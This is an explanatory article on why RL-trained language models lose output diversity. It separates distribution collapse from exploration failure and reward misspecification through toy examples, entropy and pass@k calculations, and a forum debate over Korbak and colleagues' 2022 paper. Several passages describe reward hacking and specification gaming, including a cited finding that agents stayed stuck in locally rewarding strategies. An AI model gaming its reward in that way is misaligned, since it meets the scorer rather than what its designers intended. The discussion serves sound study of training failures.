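# How distribution collapse differs from exploration failure and reward misspecification in language models trained by reinforcement learning

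## Three explanations for the same symptoms

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces several outputs for a prompt, a scorer gives each output a number, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use this method to make chat assistants more helpful, with a scorer that imitates human judgements, and to make models better at mathematics and programming, with a program that checks the answer. It often works, but after enough training some models give nearly the same answer every time, fall back on stock phrases, or write text that no longer reads well.

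Researchers usually offer one of three explanations. In distribution collapse (also called mode collapse or diversity collapse), training concentrates the model's probability on one or a few outputs even though other good outputs exist. In exploration failure, the model doesn't learn better outputs because training rarely or never sampled them. In reward misspecification, the reward ranks outputs differently from how the designers want them ranked. Each problem needs a different fix, but the three are easy to confuse because the resulting models can look alike.

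### The model as a distribution, and what training does to it

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text. So for any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over complete outputs, called the policy in reinforcement learning.

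In a toy example, a prompt asks the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) to name a European capital. The model answers Paris with probability 0.5, Rome with 0.2, Oslo with 0.1 and Sydney, which is wrong, with 0.2.

Write π(x) for the probability of output x and r(x) for its score. Plain reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward, the average score of outputs drawn from the policy:

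J = Σ π(x) r(x)

If a checker gives 1 to a true European capital and 0 to Sydney, the base model's average reward is J = 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, start from a more general formula in which every token can receive a reward. It reduces to this average when only the finished answer receives one.

Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so the training works from samples, which practitioners call rollouts. A policy-gradient update takes a rollout x, compares its score with a baseline b, and moves the model's parameters θ accordingly:

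change in θ ∝ (r(x) − b) ∇ log π(x)

The last factor is the direction that moves the parameters to make x more likely. A score above the baseline moves them in that direction, and a score below it moves them in the opposite direction. In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the baseline is the average score of a group of rollouts for the same prompt. If a group of eight contains four Parises, two Romes and two Sydneys, the average score is 0.75, so each Paris and each Rome is 0.25 above the baseline and each Sydney is 0.75 below it.

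Oslo is also a right answer, but it was not sampled, so its score does not affect the update. Its probability falls slightly, because the total must stay at 1 and Paris has gained. That holds in a toy model where each answer has its own parameter. In a real network the answers share parameters, so the effect on unsampled outputs is harder to predict. When all eight rollouts are right, every difference is zero and the group produces no update.

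### The symptoms, and what the measures miss

Reward maximisation caused degeneration in language models before chat assistants existed. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites cases from translation, summarisation, story generation, video captioning, dialogue and code generation. It describes the damage as a loss of fluency and diversity, and lists perplexity, entropy and the frequency of repetitions as measures of it.

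Repetition is the easiest symptom to count, but counting it doesn't identify the cause. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a training collapse in a setting where a teacher model scores a student model's own outputs. The signs included severe repetition, which looks like distribution collapse. But the researchers traced the problem to a bad reward, because the teacher's scores did not always match the quality of the response. The student recovered once they masked the pathological responses.

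Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under some language model, and a high value suggests garbled writing. Stock sentences are very probable, so a model that keeps producing the same bland sentence can still have low perplexity.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is: H = −Σ π(x) log π(x). It is 1.22 for the toy model (with natural logarithms) and zero for a model that always outputs Paris. For longer texts, entropy can be calculated over different things. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) computed it in two ways on mathematics problems, with 32 responses per question. Token-level entropy is the average uncertainty over each next token. Answer-level entropy measures how spread out the final answers are, regardless of the working.

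For ProRL, a small reasoning model from a long reinforcement-learning run, average token-level entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while answer-level entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. For the larger DAPO-32B, token-level entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 and answer-level entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. Both models took more varied steps but reached fewer different answers. Someone tracking only token-level entropy would have concluded that diversity was growing.

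A fall in answer-level entropy isn't necessarily harmful either. Accuracy rose in both models (ProRL went from 54.5% to 65.4%), and a model that drops its wrong answers has fewer answers left. If the toy model stopped outputting Sydney and kept the other three answers in proportion, its entropy would fall from 1.22 to 0.90 without losing anything useful. But a fall in entropy doesn't prove that a model has improved. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) grouped 256 responses per question by final answer and found lower entropy after training at every level of difficulty, including questions the base model almost never solved. On those hard questions, the trained model often settled on a wrong answer.

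Stock phrasing is harder to catch because the words can vary while the content stays the same. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open Olmo 3 models through their training stages, sampling 16 outputs per prompt. On a story-writing task, the variety of wording in one line of models rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on their scale, while the average difference in meaning between outputs fell from 0.54 to 0.20. They also separated the diversity lost by removing wrong answers from the diversity lost among correct ones. When they looked only at correct outputs, 83.4% of the drop in diversity remained on an instruction-following test, compared with 38% on a programming test.

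They also found that the models in that line lost 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning during supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning then restored about 4 points. Models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93%. So low diversity in a finished model is weak evidence that any particular training stage, including reinforcement learning, is responsible unless someone has measured diversity before and after that stage.

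Scores for individual outputs don't reveal distribution collapse. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that each output of a collapsed model can be excellent on the measured dimensions, and that the failure appears only in properties of the whole set. For example, if a model writes the same good poem ten times, each copy will score well.

The remaining measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − s)^k. It can reveal a loss that doesn't show up in single-attempt accuracy. On a leg-counting puzzle in the tests by Wu and colleagues, ProRL succeeded on 28% of questions in one attempt and the base model on 4%. With 1,024 attempts, the base model reached 40% but ProRL reached only 30%, because some solutions had become too rare for it to find.

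Pass@k results depend heavily on k. A question whose success rate is far below 1/k will usually count as unsolved, and at very large k even an occasional mistake by the checker can turn a failure into a success. Losing variety also lowers pass@k only when the model needed that variety to reach a right answer. The toy model illustrates this, since a version that outputs only Paris has a pass@k of 1 for every k, slightly better than the base model's.

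### Each cause on its own

Now give the toy model each disease separately.

*Exploration failure.* Suppose Oslo is the best answer and the scorer correctly gives it 1, with 0.6 for Paris, 0.4 for Rome, and 0 for Sydney. The base model outputs Oslo one time in ten, so a group of eight rollouts misses it with probability 0.9^8, about 0.43. If Oslo's probability stayed at 0.1, later groups would probably include it, since five in a row would all miss it only about 1.5% of the time. But its probability can fall, because Paris scores above the average in most groups without Oslo, and training then shifts probability from Oslo to Paris. Once Oslo is down to 0.05, a group misses it 66% of the time. The model can end up outputting only Paris, with an expected reward of 0.6 when 1 was available.

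*Reward misspecification.* This time the rollouts cover every answer, but the scorer gives Sydney 1 and the true capitals 0.5. Training raises the probability of Sydney until the model gives no other answer. Expected reward reaches its maximum, but the model is wrong every time. Gaining reward through an error in the reward is called reward hacking. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) uses the related term specification gaming for cases where optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true one.

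In distribution collapse, the rollouts have covered all four answers many times, and the scorer has given 1 to Paris, Rome and Oslo and 0 to Sydney, as its designer intended. The model still ends up outputting only Paris, which is always correct but leaves out Rome and Oslo.

All three models end with zero entropy. The model that failed to explore and the model that collapsed both output Paris with probability 1, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart. Distinguishing them requires knowing which outputs were sampled during training and how the scorer rated them.

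Practitioners sort failures along similar lines. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook drawn from training runs on one or a few processors, covers collapse failures and reward-driven failures in separate chapters. When reward rises while test results fall, it recommends first inspecting the components of the reward. When entropy collapses and then explodes, it recommends first checking entropy, the spread of rewards and output length. The survey by Pan and colleagues also lists diversity collapse separately from reward hacking. These classifications show that the labels are useful for debugging, but they don't show that the causes are independent.

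### The two-armed bandit and the claim of 2022

The standard example of exploration is the two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. Lever A pays out on 50% of pulls and lever B on 60%, but the gambler knows neither figure. The first two pulls of B will both lose 16% of the time. A gambler who then gives up on B loses a tenth of a payout per pull, on average, for the rest of the game. The exploration-exploitation trade-off is that the gambler can guard against this mistake only by continuing to test the lever that looks worse, which uses up some pulls that the other lever might have won.

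Exploration in this game is useful only until it shows that B is the better lever. After that, the best policy is to pull B every time, which has zero entropy but isn't a failure.

If each possible output of a language model is treated as a lever, the same reasoning recommends always choosing the single best output. Korbak and colleagues think the reinforcement-learning objective goes wrong here because it treats the language model as a policy, which should choose the optimal action, when it should be a generative model, which should capture a varied distribution. They grant that poor exploration and reward hacking make distribution collapse worse, but claim that collapse is "distinct from exploration-exploitation trade-off or reward misspecification". They support this claim with two thought experiments, one with perfect exploration and one with a perfect reward. Korbak's thesis repeats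 the passage almost word for word.

The causes are distinct, but in practice they feed each other. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which valid alternatives become less probable, so training samples them less often, and without samples there is no signal to make them more probable again. Penalising a wrong answer doesn't restore them either, because most of the freed probability goes to whichever answer is already dominant. In the toy model, a penalty on Sydney raises the probability of Paris five times as much as that of Oslo. The paper calls its subject "exploration collapse", which shows how much the terms for these causes overlap.

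The explanations mix in other ways too. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that reinforcement learning did not correct reward hacking, and attributed this to an exploration failure in which capable models got stuck in locally rewarding strategies before they had discovered the safe one. A commenter on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, the forum version of the 2022 paper, objected that collapse onto a bad output, which stalls further exploration, differs from collapse onto the best output.

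The claim requires that collapse can still occur when exploration and reward are both sound. Examining a finished model isn't enough to establish this, as the two identical Paris models show, so the following cases hold some causes fixed and vary another. Two are the thought experiments, which assume away poor exploration or a faulty reward. Others change the training itself, for instance by penalizing departures from the base model, encouraging exploration on mathematics problems, or giving rewards that carry no information.

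## A model that has tried every possible output

The first thought experiment rules out exploration failure by assuming that training has sampled every output and that the score of each one is known. Korbak and colleagues argue that the best policy would still put all its probability on the single highest-scoring output.

If the four answers in the capitals example instead score 1.0 for Paris, 0.9 for Rome, 0.9 for Oslo and 0 for Sydney, the base model's expected reward is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.77. A model that drops Sydney and keeps the other answers in the same proportions gets 0.9625, and a model that outputs only Paris gets 1.0. Most of the possible gain comes from dropping the wrong answer, but the last 0.0375 requires dropping Rome and Oslo, which are also good answers.

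### Why the maximum is a single output

Suppose one output has the highest score, r*, and every other output scores less. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the shortfall from r* can be written as

r* − J = Σ π(x) (r* − r(x))

No term in the sum is negative. The shortfall is therefore zero only if every output except the best one has probability zero.

There is also a geometric way to see this. The possible distributions over four answers form a tetrahedron, with one corner for each answer. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so moving 0.01 of probability from Rome to Paris always gains 0.001, however much Paris already has. Without diminishing returns, there is no reason to stop before the corner. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, make the same observation about whole generated sequences: without a KL penalty, the optimum typically lies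 on the boundary of the set of distributions. (If several outputs tie for best, any mixture of them is also optimal.)

This proof does not depend on how the rewards were discovered. In the earlier example of exploration failure, Oslo was the best answer but training settled on Paris. Perfect exploration would fix that mistake and raise the expected reward from 0.6 to 1.0, but the model would then output only Oslo.

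The proof identifies the maximum but doesn't show that training reaches it. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that it does in a simple setting. Each action has its own parameter, and each update uses the exact gradient, calculated from the rewards of all the actions, so there is no sampling error. The update changes each parameter in proportion to π(x)(r(x) − J). For the base model in the capitals example, that gives +0.115 for Paris, +0.026 for Rome, +0.013 for Oslo and −0.154 for Sydney. Rome and Oslo score above the average of 0.77, so their parameters rise. But the parameter for Paris rises much more, and once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, Rome and Oslo are less likely after the first step than before it.

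In this setting, the shortfall in expected reward shrinks roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of updates, but never reaches zero. As *Score-Aware Policy-Gradient and Performance Guarantees using Local Lyapunov Stability* (2023) explains, a softmax policy (one that turns parameters into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them) becomes deterministic only as its parameters go to infinity. A run that stops early therefore keeps some variety in its outputs only because it hasn't converged.

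The starting probabilities greatly affect how fast a policy learns. Mei and colleagues tried three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to the optimum after 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, it drifted towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to escape. Someone looking at that run halfway through might diagnose an exploration failure, even though every update used all three rewards.

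When all actions start out equally likely, by contrast, the probability of the best action rises at every step. Keeping probability spread out early in training, as exploration methods try to do, can therefore help the model reach the single best action sooner.

### Uniform samples with and without a correction

Korbak and colleagues describe perfect exploration as sampling sequences uniformly instead of from the policy. Nobody could do this with real text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Even as a thought experiment, the description is incomplete. Expected reward is an average over the policy's own outputs, so the effect of uniform sampling on the optimum depends on how training uses the samples.

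One option is to correct for the difference with importance weights. If μ(x) is the probability of sampling x, each sample gets the weight π(x)/μ(x), and the average becomes

Σ μ(x) · [π(x)/μ(x)] · r(x) = Σ π(x) r(x)

With four answers, uniform sampling draws each one a quarter of the time. The weights for the base model are 2 for Paris, 0.8 for Rome, 0.4 for Oslo and 0.8 for Sydney. The weighted average reward is (2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0)/4 = 0.77, as before. Since the objective hasn't changed, its optimum is still a model that outputs only Paris.

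This correction is hard to use in practice. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) explains that the weight for a sequence is a product of many per-step ratios, which makes the estimates very noisy. Cao and colleagues add that the variance typically grows exponentially with sequence length. This noise makes the optimum harder to reach but doesn't change where it is.

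The other option is to leave out the weights and apply the ordinary update, r(x) ∇ log π(x), to each uniform sample. On average, this update climbs a different objective:

Σ r(x) log π(x)

At the objective's maximum, r(x)/π(x) is the same for every output with a positive reward, so each output's probability is proportional to its reward. The rewards add up to 2.8, so the probabilities are 0.357 for Paris, 0.321 each for Rome and Oslo, and 0 for Sydney.

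The logarithm preserves variety because extra probability adds less to the objective when an output already has a lot of it. The resulting model kept Rome and Oslo because training maximised a different objective from expected reward. Its expected reward is only 0.936, which is lower than the Paris-only model's.

Adding 1 to every score confirms that the objective has changed. The addition does not change which policy has the highest expected reward, but under the uncorrected objective, Sydney reappears with a probability of 15%.

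Subtracting a constant matters too. When samples come from the current policy, the baseline reduces noise without changing the average update. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, proved that with a fixed sampling distribution and no importance weights, the baseline affects where training ends up. Applying their formula to the capitals example gives these results:

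| Training on uniform samples | Paris | Rome | Oslo | Sydney | Expected reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| With importance weights | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| No weights, baseline 0 | 0.357 | 0.321 | 0.321 | 0 | 0.936 |
| No weights, baseline 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0 | 0.942 |
| No weights, baseline 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |

The average score under uniform sampling is 0.7, so subtracting the average, as is common, brings the collapse back. This doesn't replace importance weights, because the output that survives is the one with the largest μ(x)(r(x) − 0.7). Under uniform sampling that is also the best output, but under uneven sampling it could be a second-best output that is drawn often.

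If wrong answers score −1 and training uses neither weights nor a baseline, the objective can increase without limit as the probability of a wrong answer approaches zero. When Le Roux and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model this way on grade-school mathematics, performance improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end the outputs were overwhelmingly degenerate. So leaving out the correction isn't a reliable way to preserve variety.

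Any variety preserved this way may not last, because developers usually replace the sampling model with a newer version from time to time. If the baseline is zero and training converges before each replacement, each round multiplies every answer's probability by its reward and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Starting from the base model, the probability of Paris reaches 0.65 after one round, 0.83 after ten and 0.997 after fifty, so Rome and Oslo avoid falling towards zero only if the sampling distribution stays fixed.

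### Three meanings of exploration

Much of the confusion comes from using the word "exploration" for three different things:

- **Information about rewards** means knowing how good each output is.
- **Randomness during training** means continuing to sample outputs other than the current favourite.
- **Variety in the finished model** means that users get different answers when they ask repeatedly.

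Random sampling, information and variety don't always occur together. The exact-gradient experiments by Mei and colleagues used complete information and no random sampling. A model that samples the answer "Rome" for the millionth time is still sampling randomly, but it learns almost nothing. Someone who asks for ten different story ideas wants variety even if the model has nothing left to learn.

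Knowing the reward of every possible output doesn't make a model's outputs varied when the objective is expected reward and one output is best. This also holds when training samples outputs at random, as long as the update still follows expected reward. It doesn't apply to methods that build variety into the objective or the rule for choosing outputs, even when their inventors call them exploration methods.

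One such method, described by He, Ye and colleagues (2026) in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, comes close to the thought experiment. It scores each possible next step by the chance of reaching a right answer if all later steps are random. They tested it on a small problem in which a program builds three-letter strings from A, B, C and D, four of which are right. Always choosing the highest-valued step produced only one right string, BDC. Choosing steps at random, with higher-valued steps more likely, produced all four.

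The four strings were equally good, so the reward didn't favour BDC over the others. Both versions also used values from the same uniformly random policy. The difference came from the rule for choosing steps.

The version for language models is only an approximation because it learns from the model's own samples. On a puzzle that asked for equations making 70 from 21, 35, 1 and 14, a model trained with this method found 17 different solutions, while one trained with GRPO found 3. He et al. attribute the method's performance to sustained exploration, but the small problem suggests that the selection rule accounts for at least some of the variety.

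*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) draws a related distinction between historical exploration, which encourages broader coverage over the course of training, and batch exploration, which encourages different answers within the same batch. The paper notes that historical exploration can, in principle, still end in a nearly deterministic policy. The two approaches complemented each other in its experiments, so trying more answers during training may well help variety in practice. The thought experiment shows only that this isn't guaranteed.

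### Permanent and temporary entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus is a common way to keep a policy random. Training maximises J + τH instead of J alone, where H is the policy's entropy and τ sets the size of the bonus. Mei and colleagues give the exact optimum, in which the probability of each output x is proportional to exp(r(x)/τ).

With τ = 0.1, the capitals model would output Paris with probability 0.576, Rome and Oslo with 0.212 each, and Sydney with about 0.00003. The expected reward would be 0.958. With τ = 1, Sydney's probability would be 0.116 and the expected reward would fall to 0.827. A permanent bonus therefore prevents collapse onto a single answer by changing the objective, but a large bonus also keeps the probability of bad answers well above zero.

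The bonus isn't a very good way to gather information either. It depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't distinguish an answer never tried in training from one scored thousands of times. Mei and colleagues say that the exploration it encourages isn't sensitive to uncertainty about what remains unknown. They also show that the bonus speeds up convergence even with exact gradients, when there is nothing left to discover, so at least part of its benefit must come from making the optimisation easier.

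With a temporary bonus, training can converge to the single best action. Mei and colleagues analyse a two-stage method that first trains with the bonus until the best action is the most probable one, which protects training from a bad starting point. The method then switches the bonus off, and ordinary training converges to that action. *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (2024) reaches a similar result by reducing the bonus in several stages. It calls the policy learned under a permanent bonus "biased" because the paper's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward. In the capitals example, removing that bias means removing Rome and Oslo as well as Sydney.

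## A reward that ranks every output correctly

The second thought experiment rules out reward misspecification by assuming that the reward matches human preferences on every possible output, so the highest-scoring output, x*, really is the best one. Maximising expected reward leads the model to produce x* every time, but Korbak and colleagues maintain that even with this reward "we still would not want the LM to generate only x*".

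Suppose a geography teacher writing a quiz asks the capitals model for a European capital ten times, and it answers Paris each time. If the teacher slightly prefers Paris to Rome or Oslo in any single comparison, the scores of 1.0 for Paris and 0.9 for each of the others are correct. The quiz is still useless, because the teacher needed variety across the ten answers, which scores for individual answers don't measure.

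It is very generous to assume that a reward can rank every output correctly. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier projects in which human annotators agreed only 68% and 72% of the time, and they doubt that there is a single ground truth for a reward to match. If 60% of people prefer one summary and 40% prefer the other, no ranking of the two is right for everyone. The thought experiment sets this disagreement aside to test whether one correct ranking would be enough.

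### Tasks with one best answer

Korbak and colleagues concede in a footnote that for some tasks, such as translation or summarization, a user arguably cares only about the single best output. They give two reasons to keep a full distribution anyway.

The distribution carries information about the model's uncertainty. Suppose that when a model is asked for the capital of Australia, it answers Canberra with probability 0.7 and Sydney with probability 0.3. A user who samples ten answers and sees three Sydneys knows to check, whereas a collapsed model gives the same answer ten times whether it is right or wrong. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with probability 0.7 are right about 70% of the time. The footnote mentions evidence that larger models are often well calibrated, and calibration makes them safer to use when mistakes have serious consequences.

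The other reason is that a model's most probable output is often poor, and methods that use the whole distribution can do better. Suppose a model has six solutions to a mathematics problem that reach the right answer, each with probability 0.1, and one that reaches a wrong answer, with probability 0.4. The most probable solution is wrong, even though a single sample is right 60% of the time. *Self-consistency* means sampling several solutions and taking the most common final answer. In this example, that answer is right 68% of the time with five samples and 85% of the time with 25.

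Translations rarely repeat word for word, so counting identical outputs doesn't work well. *Minimum Bayes risk decoding* instead picks the candidate that is most similar, on average, to the model's outputs. Suppose a model produces one odd translation with probability 0.3 and seven close paraphrases of a good translation with probability 0.1 each. The similarity is 0.9 between two paraphrases, 0.1 between a paraphrase and the odd translation, and 1 between any output and itself. The odd translation has an average similarity of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and each paraphrase has 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.67. The method picks a paraphrase, although the odd translation is the most probable output.

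Both methods need samples that differ from each other. Twenty-five copies of one solution can't outvote anything.

These are good reasons to keep some variety in a real model, but they don't fit the thought experiment very well. In the thought experiment, x* is the best output, which may not be the one an imperfect model assigns the highest probability. If a model gave the best translation of every sentence, minimum Bayes risk decoding couldn't improve on it, and there would be no uncertainty left to measure. The footnote's benefits arise because a real model can't always identify the best answer, especially on prompts that weren't in its training data.

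Calibrated uncertainty also doesn't require random answers, because the model can state its confidence as part of its answer. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, let p be the stated confidence, and set the reward to c − (c − p)². If an answer is right with probability s, the expected reward is highest at p = s, where it equals s². If Canberra has a 70% chance of being right and Sydney has a 30% chance, "Canberra, 70% sure" earns 0.49 on average and "Sydney, 30% sure" earns 0.09. The best policy always answers "Canberra, 70% sure", so it has zero entropy and is still calibrated.

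In the remaining tasks, such as the quiz or a request for story ideas, people want several different outputs even when nothing is uncertain.

### Whether the best policy should be random

One commenter on the forum version of the paper agreed with much of the analysis but disputed this claim, arguing that in practice training should often aim for a policy with zero entropy, because the optimal action is not random. The Australian example supports the objection. By its own estimate, a model that always answers Canberra is right with probability 0.7, while a model that samples from its beliefs is right with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Sampling lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points, with no benefit to a user who asks only once.

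Another commenter said that a forecaster with a limited model of the weather should give a distribution, because the weather is chaotic. But when someone wants the shortest path through a maze, spreading probability over the next few shortest paths would only make the answer worse.

The first commenter accepted that randomness can help when a user draws several samples and the model has no memory of the earlier ones. But the commenter argued that the correct reward in that setting is for solving the problem given that the earlier tries failed. An answer then becomes less valuable the more it resembles the earlier ones, so maximising the reward no longer leads to zero entropy. The commenter thought most uses of language models aren't like this. Where variety does matter, the commenter's long-run solution was to put it in the reward, although that is hard in the short run. Staying close to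 the distribution of web text seemed "more of a hack" to the commenter, and a strange way to get ten different samples from ten parallel runs.

A third objection concerned agents. A model that queries a search engine or talks to a person has to act on what comes back, and the commenter thought such a system needs an optimal policy, not a generative model. The commenter also complained that the paper called collapse bad without really justifying it, and wrote that if diversity is valuable in itself, it belongs in the objective.

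Korbak accepted part of this. He replied that in the interactive case a policy is a collection of distributions, one for each situation, and that each is likely to collapse onto the best action for that situation. He added, "Arguably, that's what you want in RL." He attributed the remaining disagreement to a philosophical difference over whether a language model should be a decision-maker acting in a world or a model of a distribution over texts. Closeness to the original distribution may be useful to a decision-maker only as a means to something else. But he suggested that staying close to human knowledge and patterns of inference might be valuable in itself for a conversational system meant to hold knowledge and reason with common sense.

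He also defended web text as a starting point because it might already roughly match human preferences. Training would then only have to adjust it, and the reward would only have to be reliable on similar texts. He added that a perfect reward model may be an unrealistic assumption. Another participant similarly argued that if people will never be able to give good feedback on complex tasks, staying close to existing data protects the model from optimising for bad feedback.

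These replies are sensible, but they drop the thought experiment's assumption that the reward is perfect. If the reason to stay close to web text is that the reward is unreliable, that reason doesn't apply to avoiding x* when the reward is perfect. The part of Korbak's position that still applies is the claim that some language models should represent a distribution because people want the distribution itself. The critics can accept this too, and then ask why the reward doesn't account for it.

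### No score for single outputs makes variety optimal

The kind of reward determines how far a designer can follow the critics' advice. If the reward gives each output a fixed score, no choice of scores will work.

To see this, take any policy that gives positive probability to at least two outputs, a and b, with r(a) ≥ r(b). Move an amount ε of probability from b to a. The expected reward changes by

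ε (r(a) − r(b)) ≥ 0

The new policy is at least as good as the old one, so the old one can't be the only optimum. If r(a) is greater than r(b), the old policy isn't optimal. A spread-out policy can therefore be optimal only when every output it produces has the highest score. In that case, any other way of dividing the probability among those outputs is also optimal, including giving it all to one of them.

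The proof also applies to rescaled scores. Raising Rome and Oslo to 0.999, or taking the logarithm of every positive score, still gives each output one fixed score. As long as Paris scores even slightly higher than the others, the optimum is to say Paris every time. Raising all three to exactly 1.0 removes the incentive to favor Paris but adds no incentive for variety. A model that says each capital a third of the time has an expected reward of 1, and so does a model that says only Oslo. Noise in the scores doesn't help either, because expected reward depends only on each output's average score.

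Whether an ordinary reward can score variety depends on what counts as one output. If the teacher asks for a list of ten capitals, the whole list is one output, and the reward can score it for variety. A completely deterministic model can then produce ten different capitals.

Memory has the same effect. Suppose the prompt includes the answers already given, and repeats score 0. The best policy is then to say Paris, then Rome or Oslo, then whichever is left. If the reward slightly favored Rome over Oslo, each step would have exactly one best answer, and the best policy would not be random. This is roughly the reward the first commenter had in mind, and it gives the teacher a better quiz than random sampling would. But across separate requests, the model cannot see its earlier answers, so variety has to come from randomness. The proof shows that no fixed score for single outputs can make such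 a random policy the unique optimum.

### Scoring several answers together

One way to avoid the proof's conclusion is to score groups of samples, as pass@k does. It counts a group as a success if at least one of its k answers is right.

Suppose exactly one of two answers is right. Answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4, and the model can't find out which. If it gives A with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of success is

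pass@k = 0.6 (1 − (1 − p)^k) + 0.4 (1 − p^k)

The first term covers the case where A is right and the model says A at least once, and the second covers the same for B. Always saying A gives 0.60 for every k, because repeating a wrong answer doesn't help. Saying A with probability 0.6 gives 0.52 for one attempt but 0.76 for two.

| How the model answers | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
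| Always A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A with probability 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| A with probability 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| A first, then B (needs memory) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For two independent attempts (k = 2), the unique best choice is p = 0.6. This equals the probability that A is right, but only when k = 2. With four attempts, the best p is about 0.53, and it gets closer to one half as k grows.

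This doesn't contradict the proof. Pass@2 gives each *pair* of answers a fixed score, which averages 0.6 for two As, 0.4 for two Bs and 1 for one of each. If the model could choose pairs directly, it would put all its probability on a mixed pair, as the proof implies. Because its attempts are independent, it can only make mixed pairs likely, and with p = 0.6 they come up 48% of the time. The model scores 0.76 rather than 1.00 because it makes the second attempt with no memory of the first, which again favours the first commenter's view that randomness is a substitute for something better.

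However, pass@k rewards variety only when it raises the chance that at least one of the k answers is correct. A model that always answers Paris already has a pass@k of 1, so adding Rome and Oslo can't raise it. Optimising pass@k therefore doesn't protect variety among correct answers, and wouldn't help the teacher.

For that, the score has to count different good answers. Return to the scores of 1.0 for Paris, 0.9 for Rome and Oslo and 0 for Sydney, and let the model answer twice independently. The pair's reward is the sum of the scores of the *different* answers in it, so Paris and Rome earn 1.9 but two Parises earn only 1.0. An answer x appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − π(x))², which makes the expected reward

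Σ r(x) (1 − (1 − π(x))²)

Each extra unit of probability on an answer now adds less expected reward than the one before. At the optimum, r(x)(1 − π(x)) is the same for every answer the model uses, which gives probabilities of 0.379 for Paris, 0.310 each for Rome and Oslo, and 0 for Sydney. The expected reward for the pair is 1.56, compared with 1.0 for a model that says only Paris.

So a spread-out policy can be the only optimum even when the scores are perfect, everything is known and one answer is best. The average score of a single answer then falls from 1.0 to 0.938. The optimal policy would still give no probability to a fifth answer that scored 0.6, and only a little to one that scored 0.7.

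A group reward changes how training assigns credit to each rollout. Suppose a group of three contains Paris twice and Rome once. GRPO compares each score with the average of 0.967, so the update favours both Paris rollouts and disfavours Rome. With a reward for different answers, a natural way to credit a rollout is by how much the group's total would fall without it. Removing one Paris leaves the total unchanged because the other is still there, while removing Rome lowers it by 0.9. The update therefore favours Rome, even though Rome has the lower score.

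By 2025, researchers had begun to train models directly on pass@k, partly because GRPO can raise accuracy on single attempts while lowering pass@k. If one attempt succeeds with probability s, a small increase in s raises pass@k by k(1 − s)^(k − 1) times as much. With k = 8, that factor is about 3.8 for a question that the model solves one time in ten, and less than one millionth for a question that it solves nine times in ten. Training therefore shifts almost entirely to the harder questions and does little to move the model from mostly right to always right.

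Group rewards don't fix exploration failure, though. If the model solves a question once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight contains no right answer 92% of the time, and scoring the eight failures together gives no more information than scoring them separately. A designer also has to decide which outputs count as different. This is easy for capitals but harder for stories, where a reward for different wording could produce ten versions of the same plot.

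### A reward that depends on the policy

The other way around the proof is to let an output's reward depend on how often the model produces it. The entropy bonus discussed earlier can be written like this. The objective J + τH is the average of

r(x) − τ log π(x)

The adjusted reward adds a bonus that is larger for rarer answers. At the optimum for τ = 0.1, where Paris has probability 0.576 and Rome 0.212, the adjusted reward is 1.0 + 0.055 = 1.055 for Paris and 0.9 + 0.155 = 1.055 for Rome. It is also 1.055 for Oslo and for Sydney, whose tiny probability gives it a very large bonus.

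All the answers tie, as the proof shows they must, but this tie is stable, unlike one between fixed scores. If Paris becomes more common, its adjusted reward falls below that of the others and training shifts probability back. When fixed scores tie, nothing restores the balance.

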